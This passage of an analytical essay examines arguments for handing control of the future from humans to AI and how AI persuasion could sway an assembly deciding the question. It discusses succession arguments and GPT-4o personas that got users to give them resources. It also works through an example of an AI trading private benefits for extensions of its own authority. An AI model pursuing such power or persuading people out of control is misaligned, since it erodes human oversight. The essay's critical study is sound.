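He wants to hand decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics and change their priorities when they find a good argument for it. Evolution never selected humans for goodness, but developers can build AI with moral aims in mind, so he sees no comparable limit on how compassionate or honourable AI could become. He also expects superintelligent AI to be better at hard practical questions, such as how to divide resources in space without wasting them on competition. If technology starts to change very quickly, many of these decisions may have to be made faster than any human could manage.

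He thinks today's models are already nicer and more reflective than people. This part of the case is shaky because companies train models to be pleasant, and pleasantness in conversation is poor evidence of how a system would use power.

Much of the argument depends on how much he thinks humanity stands to lose. He compares three futures. In an "optimal" world, the correct values guide everything. In a "compromise" world, AI systems follow a bargain among reasonable moral views, perhaps by giving each view seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the supporters it would have after ideal reflection. An "unguided" world resembles the present one, which nobody directs according to a moral theory. He guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world.

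On Bentham's Bulldog's guesses, if an optimal world is worth 100, an unguided world is worth less than 1. A hand-off with a 2% chance of an optimal world and a 98% chance of a worthless one would have an expected value of 2, more than twice that of leaving humans in charge. He doesn't recommend that gamble, and it looks much worse if a failed hand-off could produce a future full of suffering. But the example shows how strongly his guesses favour a hand-off before he has said anything about AI's abilities. Someone who thinks ordinary human life contains a good share of what matters will reject those guesses.

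He answers the objection that a hand-off would disenfranchise humans by saying that voters already hand most decisions to representatives. He adds that digital minds might vastly outnumber people, so keeping humans in power would exclude far more beings than it protects. That second answer works only if such minds will exist and be moral patients. He also suggests a deal in which humans keep the solar system and AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

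### Advice that people would ignore

Under a more cautious plan, humans would stay in charge and AI would advise them, but Bentham's Bulldog thinks they would ignore the advice they most needed. If AI systems discovered a correct but strange moral conclusion, people "might not believe the AIs", just as they rarely defer to experts on moral questions now. Even if people did believe the AIs, they might not act on the conclusion, since many who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. He also expects any new moral advice from AI to tend to be unwelcome, because people have already made the moral changes they found easy to accept. He compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

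The chess comparison assumes most of what is in dispute. Carlsen's results prove that he is the better player, and he and the beginner both want to win. Nobody has a similar record of an AI's moral successes, and a human who vetoes an AI's decision may be objecting to its aim.

The persuasion experiments also weaken the case for his worry. An AI that can change minds about policy might also persuade people of a true moral conclusion, so humans could benefit from its wisdom without giving up control. He could reply that most of the effect fades within months, and that agreeing is easier than acting. But if people forget good advice that quickly, they also seem unlikely to hand over control permanently because of a good argument. Perhaps for this reason, he describes routes to a hand-off that don't require people to accept each of the AI's conclusions. Rival groups might all agree to let AI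 decide because each expects the AI to prove it right, or societies might give political rights to digital minds, who would eventually outvote everyone else.

### Six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only once AI systems met six conditions:

- They are aligned. The evidence could be good behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or an inspection of their internal workings.
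- They are good at philosophy, which includes sometimes holding moral views that people don't hold and changing their minds in response to evidence.
- They have no wish to lock in their current values.
- Their preferences are coherent and change only for good reasons, which isn't true of current models.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question. For most decisions, he wants "immense cognitive superiority".
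- They have proved themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then through a period in which humans make the big decisions in consultation with them.

To guard against a company or government building an AI that serves only its maker, he suggests acting only on plans that the leading models from several developers all endorse, and having investigators check for collusion.

An AI could meet the philosophy condition just by being persuasive. He proposes asking professional philosophers whether they consider AI better at philosophy than the best humans, but an AI that could defend any position brilliantly would probably impress philosophers too. None of the six conditions directly requires an AI to be less convincing when it is wrong.

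If a hand-off happened early, he would want humans to have a legal way to take power back, something like a constitutional convention. He doubts that trying AI control first is riskier than trying human control first, since either could later give way to the other. This is hard to accept, because humans who have handed over power can recover it only if far more capable systems let them. Forethought's summary of an interview with him also includes the opposite possibility, that we should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens, so that we couldn't reverse the hand-off. This would protect a wise hand-off from being foolishly reversed, but it would also keep us from undoing a mistaken one.

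### Losing to someone who knows more

The essay has an awkward implication for debating rules, though they aren't its subject. If an AI wins arguments because it understands more, an organiser who discounts what it says is discarding information. Fairness would then depend only on responsiveness to reasons, not on equal capability.

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) supports part of this. Binder argues that most persuasion works by showing someone that an action really is in their interests. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both the listener and itself. Its skill at honest persuasion is therefore a lower limit on how persuasive it could become, and Binder expects even that limit to exceed human ability.

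His example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job carried almost no formal power. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable. He learned which senators wanted which seats, arranged exchanges that left them better off, and gained influence in return. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they still took the deals. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find far more such deals.

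Binder doesn't find this reassuring, because a deal that each person gains by accepting can leave everyone worse off if they all accept. Suppose an AI offers each of 100 assembly members a private benefit worth 10 units in return for supporting a small extension of its authority. Each extension makes the AI harder to control, which leaves every member 1 unit worse off. A member who accepts is therefore 9 units better off than if they had refused, whatever the others do. But if all 100 accept, each gains 10 and loses 100. The AI could truthfully tell every member that they would be better off accepting, and the assembly would still end up worse off. So when an AI persuades someone to support a hand-off, it matters whether it convinced them that the hand-off was good or only that they would gain by supporting it.

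Competition between AI systems might get people better terms. But Binder thinks a slightly better AI could use its early gains to find even better deals, until it had little competition left.

### Persuasion without moral progress

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI researcher Jan Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. His example is the GPT-4o personas whose users gave them resources and campaigned for AI rights. Hardly anyone would want GPT-4o to run the future, yet it persuaded these users, and later systems will be more persuasive.

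The example shows that a system can become persuasive without becoming wise, though a persuasive system may still be wise. Bentham's Bulldog also wouldn't hand power to GPT-4o, which fails several of his conditions.

Most of Kulveit's post explains why successionist ideas might spread whether or not they are true. People who build AI have usually heard the arguments that it could destroy humanity but build it anyway, which is hard to reconcile with thinking of themselves as good. Other people feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction, or have always believed that technology makes life better. Kulveit thinks ideas spread more easily when they relieve tensions like these, and that successionism relieves them very well because it presents the builder as a hero and the end of human control as progress.

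The materials for such an ideology already exist. Kulveit mentions contempt for humans as "dumb apes", comparisons between loyalty to humanity and racism, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children". A persona that claims to be conscious can attract human protectors, while companies want assistants that seem harmless and content. Kulveit therefore expects AI systems to spread milder versions of these ideas, about AI partnering with humans rather than replacing them.

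He considers successionism false and dangerous, but he doesn't permanently rule out a hand-off. He wants people to become much wiser first, individually and together, and says a decision by that wiser humanity would be a very different matter. His disagreement with Bentham's Bulldog is therefore largely about whether humans can and should grow wiser before AI systems take over, or should leave most of that growth to the AI systems.

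### An explanation that fits any belief

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in a comment that someone could write almost the same post about AI safety. He also thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Other commenters offered similar psychological explanations for fear of AI. One cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people who fear AI enjoy feeling they know a momentous secret. Another wondered whether near-certainty of doom might be the comfortable belief, because further bad news can't hurt much and you wouldn't be to blame for failing to prevent the disaster.

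Kulveit's own theory, that successionism spreads by soothing guilty consciences, may also appeal to people because it comforts them. Opponents of successionism may be relieved to think they don't have to take the idea seriously.

Kulveit accepted some of this, saying that he had similar concerns about the spread of ideas about doom and that using several examples would have been better. But he defended treating successionism as a special case. He argued that it doesn't help anyone predict events or solve a practical problem, so its spread needs some other explanation, and he said he knew of almost no philosophers who endorsed the forms he had described. The point about usefulness is too broad, because the belief that cruelty is wrong doesn't help anyone predict events either. The point about philosophers is stronger, but it rests on their assessment of the arguments, not on how ideas spread.

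A narrower version of Kulveit's claim holds despite the objection. If an idea would have become popular even if it were false, its popularity is poor evidence that it is true. This weakens any appeal to how many clever people at AI companies welcome succession, and equally any appeal to how many clever people fear it. It does not affect the arguments for either position.

### How AI could corrupt reflection

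Kulveit is concerned with ideas that spread through a society. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, has described how AI could damage an individual's values while the person is trying to improve them.

An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on a slightly altered one, or on a kind of image that wasn't in its training data. Dai sees no reason why human values should be free of such weaknesses. They may give sensible answers in only a small range of familiar situations and near-random ones elsewhere.

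A well-meaning AI could then do harm by accident. It might give people new powers faster than they could develop morally. If it tried to find out what they liked most, it might in effect search for whatever exploited weak points in their motivation, as makers of addictive games do. If someone asked for help with philosophy, it might sincerely offer a wrong but extremely persuasive argument.

Deliberate manipulation would be worse, and Dai thinks attackers would have an advantage. An AI trying to instil a value can easily check whether the target now accepts it, while an AI trying to protect someone has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, which is much harder to measure. Hackenburg's team could train a reward model because it had a record of how far each conversation moved someone's opinion. No comparable data set records whether a change in someone's moral views was an improvement.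 A person could cut off all outside contact, but that would also keep out the discussion they need to improve their moral views.

Dai adds that people with simple, fixed values would find it easier to protect those values than people who are morally uncertain. This is a problem for a long reflection, whose purpose is to let uncertain people find out what they think.

One reply is that human reasoning has coped with a world very unlike the one in which it evolved. People can also notice when an argument clashes with their intuitions, and slow down. Dai grants that this gives some protection, but points out that reasoning and intuition can go wrong in the same direction. He gives cults and Nazism as examples of humans exploiting other humans' weaknesses. In both cases, outsiders who hadn't been through the same persuasion could oppose it. If most people did their moral thinking with the same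 few AI systems, there might be far fewer outsiders.

It may also be hard to tell corruption from progress. Bentham's Bulldog expects human values to change enormously over long periods in any case, and says we would be appalled if the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs. That is a fair argument against freezing our values, but we would still need a way to decide which changes to welcome.

Asking people whether a change counts as manipulation may not settle the question. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that an AI might foresee that a person will say yes if the case is presented one way and no if it is presented another. The AI would then have to influence the person to ask whether the influence was acceptable. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity, also thinks that much of ethics may be specific to humans, with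 no objectively correct way to extend our moral concepts to new situations. In that case, an AI could reason faultlessly, in its own way, to conclusions that humans have no reason to adopt.

### What being persuaded is worth as evidence

Bentham's Bulldog treats an AI's arguments as a source of insight, and Kulveit and Dai give reasons to distrust them. Probability theory shows what their disagreement depends on. Take the thesis that a hand-off would make the future better, and suppose that an AI has just persuaded someone of it. Bayes' rule tells them how much more confident they should be than before:

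posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of being persuaded if the thesis is true ÷ chance of being persuaded if it is false)

The prior odds are the odds a person gave the thesis before the conversation. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If the AI's chance of persuading them was 48% with a true thesis and 24% with a false one, the likelihood ratio is 2. This doubles the odds to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

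To illustrate the rule, suppose an AI argues for 1,000 theses that each look 20% likely to be true, and that 200 of them are true and 800 are false.

| Chance of persuading if true | Chance of persuading if false | True theses accepted | False theses accepted | Share of accepted theses that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 24% | 96 | 192 | 33% |
| 48% | 48% | 96 | 384 | 20% |
| 95% | 90% | 190 | 720 | 21% |
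| 10% | 1% | 20 | 8 | 71% |

Suppose a listener is 20% confident in a thesis before losing an argument about it. If they lose to an AI that persuades people 48% of the time whether or not the thesis is true, they should still be 20% confident. If the AI succeeds 95% of the time with true theses and 90% with false ones, their confidence should rise to about 21%. If they lose to a clumsy speaker who rarely persuades anyone, and hardly ever of a falsehood, it should rise to 71%.

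Losing an argument to a skilled AI can still be evidence that its conclusion is true. An AI that persuaded people of 95% of true theses and 5% of false ones would be a wonderful adviser. The evidence disappears when the AI's skill works equally well for false conclusions. Flattery is presumably such a skill, and Jones and colleagues found that it was the strategy most associated with success in their experiments.

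The quiz run by Liu and colleagues provides real figures for the same calculation. Claude persuaded people more often than human persuaders did, but agreement with Claude was weaker evidence that the answer was right. People were 1.9 times as likely to give the answer Claude argued for when it was right as when it was wrong, compared with 2.4 times for human persuaders. If an answer started with a 20% probability of being right, a person's agreement with Claude would raise that to about 33%, and agreement with a human persuader would raise it to about 38%.

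Even those ratios overstate the evidence from persuasion, because they count people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone scored about 70%, so someone who ignored their partner would agree with a right suggestion about 70% of the time and with a wrong one about 30%, a ratio of 2.3. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the evidence in the quiz came from what people already knew, and that Claude added none.

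The quiz assigned its persuaders a side at random, which a real adviser might choose for itself. This matters a great deal, and it is the best defence of Bentham's Bulldog's position. The full ratio is the product of two parts:

(chance that the AI argues for the thesis if it is true ÷ chance that it does so if it is false) × (chance of being persuaded by it if the thesis is true ÷ chance if it is false)

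Suppose an honest AI argues for 90% of true theses and only 30% of false ones, because it has studied them and usually gets them right. Even if its eloquence works equally well for both, the overall likelihood ratio is 3, which raises a listener's prior of 20% to 43%. All of this evidence comes from the AI's judgement that the thesis is true, and losing the argument adds none. An AI provides no such evidence if it argues for whatever its owner chooses, or if its training leads it to favour AI control regardless of the truth.

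When a very persuasive AI argues for a thesis, its failure to persuade someone can be stronger evidence about the thesis than its success. If it persuades people of 95% of true theses and 90% of false ones, it fails with 5% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. A failure therefore halves the odds that the thesis is true, lowering a prior probability of 20% to 11%. This holds only for a listener who could have been persuaded, so someone who resolved beforehand never to give in learns nothing about the thesis from remaining unconvinced.

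An assembly couldn't rely on a large majority being stronger evidence than one person's change of mind. Suppose the same AI talks with 100 members whose reactions are independent. If 95 of them accept the thesis, the combined ratio is about 5.3, and a prior of 20% rises to 57%. If 90 accept it, the probability falls to 3%. Nobody could know an AI's success rates precisely enough to use such a result. The members' reactions also wouldn't be independent, because they would probably miss the same flaws in the AI's argument.

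### Estimating the ratio for moral claims

Researchers can't measure the ratio for moral claims as Liu's team did for quiz questions, because nobody has an answer key for them. They could instead have the same AI argue for a hand-off to one group and against it to a similar group. One position is wrong, even if nobody knows which. If the AI persuaded both groups equally well, its success would evidently depend little on the truth, as happened when Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for and against conspiracy theories. An unequal result would be harder to interpret, because the more persuasive position might be the true one or just more pleasant to believe.

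A second approach is to test AI systems on questions with checkable answers and hope that their reliability carries over to moral questions. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes such a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AI systems that reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and others to simple theories. Developers would test the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the moral questions to whichever did best. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but admits that good reasoning about morality may differ from good reasoning about physics. Good moral reasoning may also depend on starting with the right intuitions, which no forecasting test would reveal.

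People already extend trust in this way, whether or not it is deserved. Students did so in experiments by Jones and colleagues, where a good record helped AI advisers more than human ones. An AI with a brilliant record in physics could therefore be very persuasive about succession even if it had learned nothing relevant from physics.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The best of those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce, as many people can tell that Derek Parfit was a great philosopher without being able to write like him. But the graders reward whatever convinces them, so the ladder could select for persuasiveness at every step. Small errors would also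 add up. If each step had a 95% chance of keeping the standard intact, the chance of keeping it intact through all ten steps would be only about 60%. According to Forethought, Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him, also doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to.

Agreement between very different systems would be better evidence, provided they wouldn't also agree on something false. Models trained on much the same human writing could easily share its mistakes. Researchers could also take moral disputes that are now settled, such as slavery, and test whether an AI argues better for the answer we accept. But today's listeners already know that answer, which would make the AI look more truthful than it was, much as listeners' knowledge did in the quiz.

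Bentham's Bulldog strongly favours handing decisions to AI. He thinks AI would probably get closer than humans to the right answers to important moral questions, even if it couldn't find them. But he puts the odds that humanity could ever build AI that does find them at "maybe 60%".

The ratio also makes sense only if a moral thesis can be true or false. Someone who doubts this could ask instead whether they would accept the thesis after careful reflection. The ratio would then compare how often the AI persuades them of things they would accept on reflection with how often it persuades them of things they wouldn't. But Dai's problem returns, because an AI that takes part in the reflection could change what they would accept, and every argument it made would then seem to pass the test.

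### Arguments that a listener cannot answer

Suppose a member of the assembly hears an AI's case for a hand-off and can't find anything wrong with it. Rejecting the conclusion may still be reasonable. Most people who see the trick proof that 1 equals 2 know it contains a mistake before they spot the division by zero, because they are surer that 1 isn't 2 than of their ability to check each step.

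Few people can be that sure about succession, but they don't need to be. If an argument has five independent premises, each 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. A listener could find every premise plausible, have no reply to any of them, and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

How much losing an argument proves also depends on the persuader's skill. If a neighbour makes an argument that someone can't answer, it may well be a good one, because most people can't construct unanswerable arguments for false claims. An unanswerable argument from an AI that can construct one for almost any claim gives the listener much less reason to change their mind. So a person can reasonably hold out longer against a more skilful persuader, as long as the skill works for false conclusions too. If the AI argues only for conclusions it has good reason to believe, discounting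 its arguments because of its skill would be a mistake, as Bentham's Bulldog's argument implies.

People have also refused to accept good arguments they couldn't answer. A slaveholder who couldn't answer an abolitionist might have told himself that clever people can argue for anything. He had a lot to lose by agreeing, which should have made him doubt his own confidence. Humans asked to give up control of the future also have a lot to lose. A member of a deliberating group could test their resistance by asking a second AI to attack the argument, or by asking themselves what evidence would change their mind. If they can't think of any, they probably aren't responding to reasons.

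A member can also take an argument seriously without acting on it yet. Suppose a good hand-off would gain 1 unit of value and a bad one would lose 3. A hand-off is then worth choosing only if the chance that it is good exceeds 75%. A member whose estimate of that chance rises from 20% to 33% after hearing the AI has learned something, but should still vote no. Bentham's Bulldog would reply that waiting has costs, particularly if events are moving faster than humans can follow. Those costs belong in the calculation and would lower the threshold, but the AI's eloquence is not a reason to lower it.

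The same discount applies to an AI's arguments for human control. If a member dismisses an AI's case for a hand-off because the AI could have argued equally well against it, they can't then rely on an equally skilful AI's case against the hand-off. They may also find that many of their own objections came from a chatbot.

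## Rules for a debate between unequal sides

Few assembly members could work out for themselves how much to discount a persuasive AI's arguments. The organisers could help by setting rules for the debate, as judges and lawmakers have done for courts and referendums, where one side often has better lawyers or more money.

### Equality of arms

The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Dombo Beheer B.V. v. the Netherlands* (1993), ruled on a dispute between a Dutch company and its bank. The company, Dombo, claimed that the bank's branch manager had orally agreed to raise its credit limit by 1.6 million guilders at a meeting with Dombo's managing director. Nobody else was at the meeting. The Dutch courts heard the branch manager as a witness but refused to hear the director, and Dombo lost. Under Dutch law at the time, nobody could testify in their own case, and the judges treated the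 director as if he were the company.

The European judges decided by five votes to four that this was unfair. They held that equality of arms gives each party a reasonable opportunity to present its case "under conditions that do not place him at a substantial disadvantage" against the opponent. The two men had negotiated as equals, so the judges saw no good reason to hear only one of them. But they awarded Dombo nothing for losing its case, because the Dutch judges might still have believed the bank after hearing the director's conflicting account.

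The test equalises opportunity, so it mainly serves the standard of equal voice. It doesn't require lawyers of equal skill, but a trial can fail it if the gap in resources is very large. In 2005 the same court ruled on the case of Helen Steel and David Morris, two campaigners whom McDonald's had sued for libel. They had no legal aid and mostly represented themselves through a 313-day trial against an experienced legal team. The court found the trial unfair, but added that a state need not give both sides identical resources.

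By analogy, an untrained person who had to argue alone against a frontier AI might have good grounds for complaint. A champion debater, who trails the AI by 4 or 5 points, would find it harder to show a "substantial" disadvantage.

### Money in referendums

In 1995 the Irish government had £500,000 of public money to persuade voters to legalise divorce. Patricia McKenna, a politician, asked the courts to stop the spending or make the government fund the other side too. The Supreme Court of Ireland, in *McKenna v. An Taoiseach (No. 2)* (1995), ruled by four to one that spending public money to promote one result was unconstitutional. Three of the four judges in the majority thought it breached the right to equality. Ministers could still campaign, give interviews and explain the proposal.

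The ruling treats both sides equally by denying each of them public money for advocacy, but it does not restrict private money. This supports equal voice, because the state may not pay to amplify one group of citizens over another. The court later restated the rule in *McCrystal v The Minister*, a 2012 case about a government booklet and website that were meant to inform voters but favoured a Yes vote. An assembly would need the same protection against one-sided briefing papers, particularly if an AI drafted them.

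By the time of the McKenna judgment, the government had already spent half the money. Yes won by 9,114 votes out of almost 1.63 million, so the result would have changed if about one voter in 360 had switched from Yes to No. An opponent of divorce challenged the result. According to The Irish Times' *A tale of two Supreme Court rulings against government referendum publicity campaigns*, the judges heard several days of expert evidence and found no proof that the campaign had any ascertainable influence. If nobody could prove an effect there, an assembly probably couldn't prove afterwards that an AI had swung its vote, so the rules have to be in place beforehand.

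The Irish rule has a drawback, since a government often knows a good deal about its own proposal. The Irish Times' *McKenna judgment was mistaken and was also central to Nice rejection* blames the ruling for helping to defeat the EU's Nice Treaty when Ireland first voted on it in 2001.

Britain limits how much each referendum campaigner may spend. *Limits on referendum expenses by permitted participants*, part of a statute, sets the limit at £5 million for an official lead campaigner and £500,000 for most others. A party's limit falls between those figures, depending on its share of the vote. For the 2016 referendum on EU membership, the limits were £7 million and £700,000, according to the Electoral Commission's *The official EU referendum campaign period opens*. Gowling WLG's *EU referendum update* adds that each lead campaigner also got a free mailing to voters, broadcasts and a grant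 of up to £600,000. These rules give both sides some basic means of persuasion and also restrict the richer one, so they serve equal capability better than the Irish rule does.

But the limits apply to each campaigner, not to each side. If both sides had a lead campaigner and one also had ten registered allies, that side could lawfully spend £14 million against the other's £7 million. The Electoral Reform Society's *Referendum spending is a murky world* warns that a campaign could split its spending among smaller groups in this way. This is legal only if the groups act independently. PoliticsHome reports that the Electoral Commission found Vote Leave had exceeded its limit by almost £500,000, because a second group had spent about £675,000 it received from Vote Leave under a common plan.

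A spending limit also restricts how much voters hear, because leaflets and broadcasts cost money. It would not have this effect on an AI in an assembly, which can produce another thousand words for almost no money and whose listeners are already in the room. Organisers who wanted the same effect would have to limit words or hours directly.

### Five measures and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested versions of five measures that an assembly on succession might adopt. None of the tests concerned succession, so applying their results to it is an inference. The accuracy figures below come from Costello and colleagues, and the disclosure figures come from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). The rest come from the latest version of the study with champion debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based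 dialogue* (2026).

| Measure | What the researchers measured | Without it (points) | With it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human length and speed | AI's lead over coached debaters | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Instruction to be accurate | Rise in belief when AI promoted a conspiracy theory | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Label saying the speaker is an AI | Shift towards the AI's position | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Label plus the AI's purpose and instructions | Shift towards the AI's position | 12.6 | 6.3 |
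| AI coaching for human debaters | AI's lead over the debaters | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Wait of five to ten months | AI's lead over human persuaders | 5.6 | 1.5 |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked by size. Coaching only partly tests the effect of giving every side equal AI help, and the debaters' improvement could be due to chance.

### Limits on length and speed

A limit on length and speed has the best evidence of closing the gap in persuasiveness itself, at least between an AI and very good human persuaders. Under this limit, equal voice means equal words as well as equal minutes.

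Slowing each conversation isn't enough, because an AI can hold many at once. A human would need 25 hours to speak privately with 100 members for 15 minutes each, while an AI could do it in 15 minutes. An assembly could require all advocacy to take place in open session, or cap each side's total hours of conversation, counting simultaneous conversations separately.

The limit removes true claims along with false ones. The slowed AI made about 25 fewer checkable claims per conversation. If 81% of those would have been accurate, the average in the *Science* study, each listener missed about 20 true claims and 5 false ones. The real loss may be smaller because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, people may be unable to absorb a rapid stream of claims or tell which ones matter. Still, one of the 20 missing true claims could have given a member good reason to change their mind.

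A side could get around the limit by attaching a long report to a short message, or by having human allies read out AI-written speeches. Developers could also train a model to fit more claims into fewer words. The slowed AI made only about two claims per message, so there is plenty of room for more.

### Accuracy rules

Accuracy rules come closest to helping people respond to reasons, because they seem to weaken the case for a false claim far more than the case against it.

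But an AI can mislead people without saying much that is false. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Under the accuracy instruction, the increase was 5.1 points.

Misleading statements would be hard to ban because people struggle to agree on what counts as one. When Jones and colleagues asked judges to look for various features in conversations, the judges agreed least about misleading statements, with scores of 0.36 and 0.44 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Misleading statements were also associated with successful persuasion, even after the researchers accounted for other features of the conversation. For now, a ban on false statements would cover most of the problem, since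 only 1.4% of conversations contained misleading statements without also containing false ones. But those persuaders faced no penalty for lying, and an accuracy rule would give them a reason to switch to statements that are true but misleading.

They could also choose which truths come into existence. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, counts this as a kind of persuasion and cites economic theory on how it works. Suppose assembly members think there is a 30% chance that a proposed AI government is safe, and would approve it at 50%. Its advocates design a safety test that every safe system passes, along with 40% of unsafe ones. They publish the design and report the result honestly:

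chance of passing = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58

chance that a system which passes is safe = 0.30 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.52

The members would reason correctly and approve the system 58% of the time, although it has only a 30% chance of being safe. A stricter test would serve them better, but no accuracy rule requires the advocates to run it. The assembly could instead commission the tests itself.

Fact-checking also removes some true information, because checkers make mistakes. In a conversation with 30 true claims and 7 false ones, a checker who was right 90% of the time would strike out about 3 true claims and miss about 1 false one. Checkers might also discourage members from raising forecasts, personal experience or moral concerns that nobody can verify.

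### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the disclosure rule in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this idea in the week before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. The label made no practical difference, and the researchers ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. In every group, including the one with no label, 98 or 99% of people said the chatbot was an AI, and 29.5% of those who hadn't seen a label remembered seeing one.

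Labels don't seem to help with written messages either, even though readers often can't tell who wrote them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages shifted support by 9.7 points on average. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Older readers, however, moved less if they saw the AI label than if they saw the human one. The word "expert" may have made the AI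 label more impressive than a plain one, and few people hold strong views on the topics tested.

Some earlier studies in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* suggest otherwise. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human as the author. But an argument that people rate poorly can still change their minds, and Gallegos and colleagues measured that change.

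A label might even help the AI, because people in Tomaino's experiments changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. They also disagreed openly less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino thinks this matters because arguing makes people come up with new reasons for what they already believe. The AI had no such advantage when people read a message they couldn't answer, which fits the result from Gallegos and colleagues.

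People may also take the label as a sign of neutrality. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) reports experiments led by Louise Lu, in which everyone read the same arguments against their own position. People who thought the arguments came from an AI were more open to them, more willing to share them and look for more, and less hostile towards the other side. They saw AI as better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. An AI advocate in an assembly would be there to persuade members, so a label that only said "AI" could mislead them. Costello and colleagues likewise found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions.

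These findings are not entirely consistent. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which an AI was about as persuasive whether or not people recognised that it was an AI. Lu's team measured openness, which may not lead people to change their opinions. On balance, an AI label probably changes little, and it seems more likely to make the AI more persuasive than less.

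Showing people the AI's instructions had a much larger effect. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. This cut the shift in opinion from about 13 points to 6.3, and the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues. People in this group argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

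An assembly could easily publish its AI advocates' instructions, but it might gain less from doing so. Members would already know that an advocate was there to persuade them, and some of the effect in the experiment may have come from learning that the chatbot had orders to conceal its purpose. General warnings also seem less effective than disclosing the exact instructions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers learned in advance that a chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. When the researchers later explained the manipulation in full, sales to these shoppers fell by 5 percentage points, about as much as among shoppers who had received no warning, so the earlier warning evidently hadn't given them the information they needed.

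Disclosing an AI's purpose could make people discount sound arguments as well as unsound ones. It also made participants think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and want stronger penalties for that campaign, which would discourage honest disclosure. A dishonest side could misstate its purpose. If a model leans towards one side because of its training, its instructions may not reveal that. Disclosure might also have less effect as people get used to seeing such notices.

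In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back more and the AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading it. An assembly could easily add a rule asking its members to try to change the AI's mind, provided that the AI really could concede a point.

### Equal AI help for every side

A modern version of McKenna's request for matching funds would be to give every side the same AI, with the aim of making them equally capable. The coaching result suggests that AI advice alone won't enable a human advocate to match the AI, so each side would probably need an AI that could speak for it.

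Even if both sides use the same model, it may not help them equally. Claude was better at promoting conspiracy theories than at debunking them, while Gemini was better at debunking. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can also favour one side by deciding what their models will argue for. Organisers could reduce this problem by using models from several developers and testing each model's arguments for both sides on a separate audience.

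They would also have to decide what counts as a side. Suppose they recognise three positions on succession: an immediate hand-off, a gradual hand-off, and permanent human control. If each position gets the same help, supporters of a hand-off get two-thirds of the total. If the help were instead split equally between those for and against a hand-off, the two hand-off camps would have to share one advocate, though they disagree about much.

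Equal help could also overwhelm the members with material. Two unrestricted AI advocates would make about 74 checkable claims to each person over two conversations, and a member's own experience might get little attention beside them. Equal help therefore works better with a limit on length. A wealthy side could evade the equal-help measure by privately paying for a more persuasive model, such as one that drafts a dozen replies and sends only the best.

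If AI advocates on opposing sides questioned each other in front of the members, each could expose facts the other had left out. Recusal would keep AI systems out of the debate altogether, but members would then lose the systems' knowledge and anything the systems could truthfully report about their own interests.

### A wait between argument and vote

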